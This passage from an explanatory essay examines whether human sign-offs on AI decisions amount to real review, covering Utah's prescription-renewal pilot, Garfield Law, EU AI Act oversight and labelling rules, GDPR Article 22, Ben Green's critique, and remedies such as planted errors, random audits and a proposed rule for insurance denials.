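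These figures depend on how carefully the doctors reviewed the cases. If they had approved everything unread, agreement would have been 100%. Their 9% disagreement suggests that they read at least some cases, but they worked for Doctronic and were reviewing decisions the AI had already made. The doctors in the patient-message experiment, who were also reviewing an AI's work, missed most of the errors. A better test would have the doctors decide each case before seeing the AI's answer. The state has since started an independent review of the data.

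Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may help patients whom the AI turned away unnecessarily. But the agreement figures predate any such change, so the company would need to test the system again.

About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that deliberate misuse could exploit, and there was no robust evidence of benefits yet. A doctor had approved every renewal in that period, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

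Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, which will no longer be true in the later phases. The American College of Physicians objects to renewals without a doctor's review at the time, because a request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. This objection is serious if the doctor would have looked at the patient's records and symptoms, but much weaker if the doctor would have clicked "approve" between appointments. Doctronic claims in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so.

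Checking a sample measures common errors well but often misses rare ones. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and doctors check 100 of them at random. If 3% are inappropriate, the doctors would expect to find about three a month, which is enough to estimate the rate after a few months. The other 27 patients would depend on a pharmacist or their own doctor to notice the error. If only one of the 1,000 renewals is dangerous, there is a 90% chance that the doctors won't check it.

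Federal regulators have done less here than for eye screening. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. But the law professor Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts haven't worked out the liability questions because hardly anyone has asked them to. She also warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to many more. Utah had pilots with four companies by October, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

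### Garfield Law

In 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield Law, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry the usual professional insurance.

The regulator also looked at how the firm would prevent errors. The system can't propose case law, which removes the easiest way for it to invent a citation. It takes each step only after the client approves, though a client such as a plumber chasing an unpaid bill may not recognise a legal mistake. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to check every document at first and later check only a sample.

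Utah plans a similar change from full checking to sampling, but it has promised not to discipline people who only lend their names to renewals. Garfield's solicitors can lose their licences over a letter they never read. They could be crumple zones too if they had no say in how the system worked. But Young helped to build the firm and can change or stop its system, so he is closer to the senior engineer than to the doctor with the quota.

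### Whether the substitutes are better than a signature

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone can stop or correct a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs and improve the system. A signature on each document is meant to provide real-time oversight, but a nominal sign-off does not. Trials, monitoring and sampling provide systemic oversight, which is more than a nominal sign-off provides, as long as someone carries them out and acts on the results.

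The eye-screening software meets that standard because its task is narrow, experts can establish the right answer, and the maker is responsible for mistakes. Utah's pilot meets it only in part until independent doctors confirm the agreement figures. Neither arrangement replaces a doctor who really examines each case and might notice something the system was not designed to check.

Replacing a lawyer's signature on an ordinary brief would be much harder. Experts often disagree about whether an argument is good, each case is different, and a test of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. Garfield avoids much of this difficulty by handling small debts and leaving out case law.

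Where testing replaces individual signatures, someone should still sign for the system. That person would attest to its measured error rate, state when the tests took place and which version they covered, and have the authority to switch the system off. Signing once a month would take far less time than signing 300 times a day, and the signer could realistically check that the statement was true.

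## Rules that require review on purpose

Some newer laws specify what a reviewer must be able to do, instead of requiring only a name. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reprint in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, tells the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people who oversee it can:

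- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- ignore, override or reverse that output, and
- stop the system safely.

In Bauer's summary, Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. As adopted in 2024, the article also requires deployers to give these staff the necessary support and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

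Together, the two articles cover most of what substantive review needs, but neither mentions time (unless it counts as "support") or gives the overseer a reason to review carefully. An insurer could train a doctor, give them full power to overrule the software, and then set a quota of 300 denials a day. A regulator could argue that this doctor can't really oversee anything, but the law sets no numerical limit to support that argument.

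Article 14 also doesn't generally require anyone to review a particular output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because a second person may otherwise approve the work without checking it, as the notaries at Wells Fargo did when they stamped what they received. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, which probably include many of the main users.

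Bauer points out that a regulator can see whether a deployer appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person could catch an error. According to Bauer, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems at least prevent a company from taking a system out of the high-risk category by adding someone who can't in practice overturn its output.

Nobody yet knows how well these duties work, because the EU has postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved their start date for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028. The regulation gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

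Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore start using a hiring system in November 2027 and avoid the oversight duties until it significantly changes the design. The same regulation weakened a general duty to make sure that staff understand AI, so companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's learning.

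### Review the text or label it

Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must label it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

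The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance" by people who know the subject. Reviewers must at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar, having another AI system review the text, or giving it cursory approval doesn't count. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the publisher loses the exemption. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but few of the older rules define review this clearly.

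An AI-written guide to edible mushrooms would probably fall under Article 50(4), because the Commission counts consumer safety as a matter of public interest. A mycologist who checked every entry could leave off the AI label even if she changed nothing, although checking alone would not earn her a copyright. An editor who earned a copyright by rearranging the species would still have to label the guide.

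A publishing company, rather than a human, can hold editorial responsibility, as long as readers can easily find its name and contact details. In that respect the rule is less strict than Rule 11, which requires an individual lawyer's signature, but it specifies the review in more detail than Rule 11 does.

Publishers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) explains that signatories promise to have suitable policies for review before publication and to make sure that someone holds editorial responsibility. Media companies can rely on their existing procedures. According to the European Commission, publishers who don't sign may receive more requests for information.

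An editorial policy is weak proof of review, because it doesn't show that anyone read a particular article. The European Commission's guidelines say that the "mere existence of an editorial policy" is not enough. For better proof, a publisher could keep the AI's draft, the reviewer's notes and the final version.

Article 50(4) also lets publishers honestly skip the review by labelling the text. American debt collectors can similarly state that no lawyer has reviewed the account. This option should reduce the number of false claims of review, but it won't eliminate them if readers avoid labelled articles, because an unlabelled article looks the same whether an editor checked it or the publisher ignored the law.

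### When a human decision is still automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Organisations can avoid the article by having a person make the final decision, so some will be tempted to have someone just click "approve". European data protection authorities have said that such token involvement doesn't count, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

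The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to an applicant scored by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

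The court therefore considered how much the score influenced the result, not whether a person was involved between the score and the refusal. By the same reasoning, Cigna's list of accepted procedures probably determined the decisions that its doctors signed. But the court did not say how often a lender must depart from the score, or what a real review involves.

The rate of agreement alone can't show whether a reviewer is checking the system's output. A loan officer who follows the score in 99 of 100 cases may be accepting scores without checking them, or may be carefully checking a system that is right 99% of the time. A bank could also make the figures look better by telling its staff to overturn a few scores at random. The only way to distinguish careful review from automatic acceptance is to find out what the officer does when the score is wrong.

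### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, such as recognising when the algorithm is wrong. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the official who supervises them and blame that official when something goes wrong.

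Much of the evidence on signatures supports Green. The doctors who answered patients' messages missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, and Michigan's fraud accusations were often wrong even after a person had reviewed them. Telling people to "remain aware" of automation bias, as Article 14 does, is unlikely to prevent it.

However, people can do some kinds of review well. An AI assistant made people faster and more accurate at checking default judgments. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by how much harm it prevents, so an unreliable reviewer can still be useful. They distinguish three levels of difficulty: taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and working with it to do better than either could alone. An official who can't spot a wrong fraud accusation may still be able to switch the software off after a hundred complaints.

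That answers the first part of Green's objection better than the second. An agency that promises its officials will catch errors can't defend that promise by showing that they can switch the system off. Gaube and colleagues accept that reviewers can add their own errors and biases, and they cite Green for the point that some oversight may be impossible for any human.

Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to submit it to public review and approval before they adopt an algorithm. He did not simply want to remove the people. This remedy is the most useful part of his argument, and Article 14 does not prevent regulators from asking for the same evidence.

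### Checklists or performance tests

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to assess human oversight. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias, and has a stop button. A performance test measures whether overseers notice and correct bad outputs while working with the system for a set period.

Checklists take few resources, but a company can pass one without preventing any harm. Performance tests give direct evidence, but they need specialists in psychology or user research, and a result from a hospital may not apply to a bank. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, since any update to the AI or change of staff could alter the result. For some duties, such as preventing unfair decisions, experts don't agree on the right answer, so there is no standard to score the overseer against. Langer and colleagues offer these as arguments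 and have no data on which method works better.

One proposal starts with a checklist and adds a performance test if the results aren't clear enough. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. Sullivan & Cromwell had policies, training and a second review, and would presumably have passed the checklist.

It would be better to use checklists and performance tests for what each can measure. An inspector with a checklist could have asked whether Cigna's doctors had the patients' records, and if they didn't, no experiment would have been needed. The doctors who answered patients' messages had the information and authority they needed, so only a performance test could have shown that they missed most of the errors.

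### Planting errors

The most direct way to test a reviewer's performance is to put known errors into their ordinary work. Airports already do something similar with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In Summit County, Utah, sheriff's deputies had to read their AI-drafted reports to catch planted errors, which took up much of the time the software saved.

Planted errors also preserve the incentive to check as AI improves. Checking a brief costs the lawyer $600 but is worth only $190 to her, because just 2% of drafts contain a serious error. Suppose her firm plants an error in one draft in ten, and she has a 95% chance of finding it if she checks. A bonus of about $4,300 for each planted error she finds would make checking worthwhile. If the AI stopped making errors altogether, the bonus would need to be about $6,300. A reviewer who would lose her job for missing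 several planted errors in a row might need no bonus.

To be 95% confident that a reviewer catches at least 95% of planted errors, an employer would have to see her catch 59 in a row. If one draft in ten contains a planted error, that takes 590 drafts. A doctor who reviews 300 denials a day would finish in two days, but a lawyer who reviews ten briefs a month would need almost five years. Planted errors are therefore best for testing people who sign in bulk, who are also the most likely to stop reading.

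Reviewers can game the test by learning what planted errors look like, warning each other, or stopping once they have found one. A reviewer who rejects every draft would catch every planted error, so the employer must also count how many good drafts she rejects. The errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes and vary in number. Someone has to remove any that the reviewer misses before the draft goes out, because a planted error that reached a court or a patient would be worse than having no test.

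### Auditing approvals as well as refusals

Planted errors show how reviewers handle mistakes that somebody anticipated, and an audit of real decisions can find mistakes that nobody did. Most organisations learn about mistakes from complaints, but while a patient may appeal against a denial, hardly anyone appeals against a payment. If an insurer judges its doctors by successful appeals, they can look perfect by approving every claim. They can also look perfect by always agreeing with the software if the insurer examines only the cases where they overruled it.

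A random sample of all decisions avoids both problems. If an outside doctor re-examines 100 decisions and finds ten wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 5% and 18%. At ten minutes per decision, the review takes about 17 hours. The estimate is too imprecise to compare two good doctors, but it is enough to show that a department has a serious problem.

Audits have revealed errors before, as in Michigan, but that doesn't show that reviewers become more careful when they expect an audit. The results also depend on how the auditor works. At Cigna, a second doctor upheld a refusal that an independent reviewer later overturned. An auditor should decide each case without seeing the first decision. The regulator should choose the sample, because a company could pick its easiest cases.

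### Deciding before the AI answers

Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, including one in which they decided first. Overall, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's explanation alone. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an employer who asks staff which design they prefer may choose a less effective one.

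The extra work is small for a short message from a patient, but a lawyer would have to plan the whole argument before opening the AI's draft. North Carolina's requirement that engineers be able to reproduce AI output without AI has the same drawback.

A hurried reviewer can type anything into the first box and then switch to the AI's answer. If the software records both answers, frequent switching would be easy to see. Hiding the AI's answer is harder. Cigna's doctors received only the claims that the software had marked for denial, so they would have known its recommendation even if the screen hadn't shown it.

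### Written reasons and limits on volume

Written reasons help people challenge a decision, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot. They are less reliable as evidence that somebody reviewed the case, because an AI system can write a plausible explanation for any decision. A narrow statement is riskier to fake because it is easier to check. Florida's lawyers, for example, vouch that the authorities they cite exist, which anyone can verify. A rule could similarly require a doctor to name the fact in the patient's record that decided the case.

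At two minutes per denial, a doctor with 300 denials a day would need ten hours to write the reasons, so the requirement would also limit how many denials one doctor could sign.

Regulators could instead limit the volume of reviews directly. Langer and colleagues mention that a standard might specify a maximum duration for oversight work. Little direct evidence shows that such limits improve accuracy, but the lawyer who sued Daniel Bock spent only four seconds on review, which was clearly too short. The difficulty is the extra labor. At ten minutes each, the 300,000 claims that Cigna's doctors denied in two months would have taken 50,000 hours instead of 100, enough to occupy roughly 150 doctors full time.

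A daily limit is also easy to evade, since a company can spread the same denials over several doctors' accounts. It guarantees only that there was time for a review, so it works best alongside planted errors.

### A new rule for insurance denials

Denials of health insurance claims are a good place to combine these methods, since insurers issue them in large numbers and doctors can often agree on the right answer. California already requires a clinician to consider the patient's own medical history. A stricter rule might say:

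1. Before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds, a licensed doctor must open the patient's record and enter a decision. The software shows its recommendation only afterwards.
2. At least one in five of the real claims that each doctor receives must be a claim the software would have paid.
3. The doctor signs a statement that they have read the relevant parts of the record, names the fact that decided the case, and says whether the software changed their mind.
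4. The regulator adds test cases with known answers. A doctor who gets too many wrong stops signing until they have had more training.
5. Outside doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals and payments without seeing the first decision.
6. The insurer sets daily limits based on how long careful reviews take. It may not reward doctors for speed or refusals, or punish them for declining to sign.
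7. If an insurer's doctors fail the tests as a group, it may not use the software to select claims for refusal until they pass.

The second item stops doctors from assuming that every claim they review should be denied. The sixth and seventh items mainly constrain the insurer, which chooses the software and sets the workload.

Suppose that for every 100 refusals doctors review, they also review 25 claims that the software would have paid and five test cases, while outside doctors re-examine five decisions. At ten minutes each, the 135 reviews take 22.5 hours. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, the reviews cost about $34 per refusal, not counting the cost of running the system. Cigna expected to save about $135 on each denied nerve test, so it could have afforded them. If reviews cost much more, paying small claims would be cheaper than reviewing them, as it once was at Cigna, though everyone's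 premiums might rise a little.

Some doctors might fail the tests even with enough time and the full record. If they do, the regulator should conclude, as Green would, that their review can't justify using the software, rather than require another signature that would only hide the problem.
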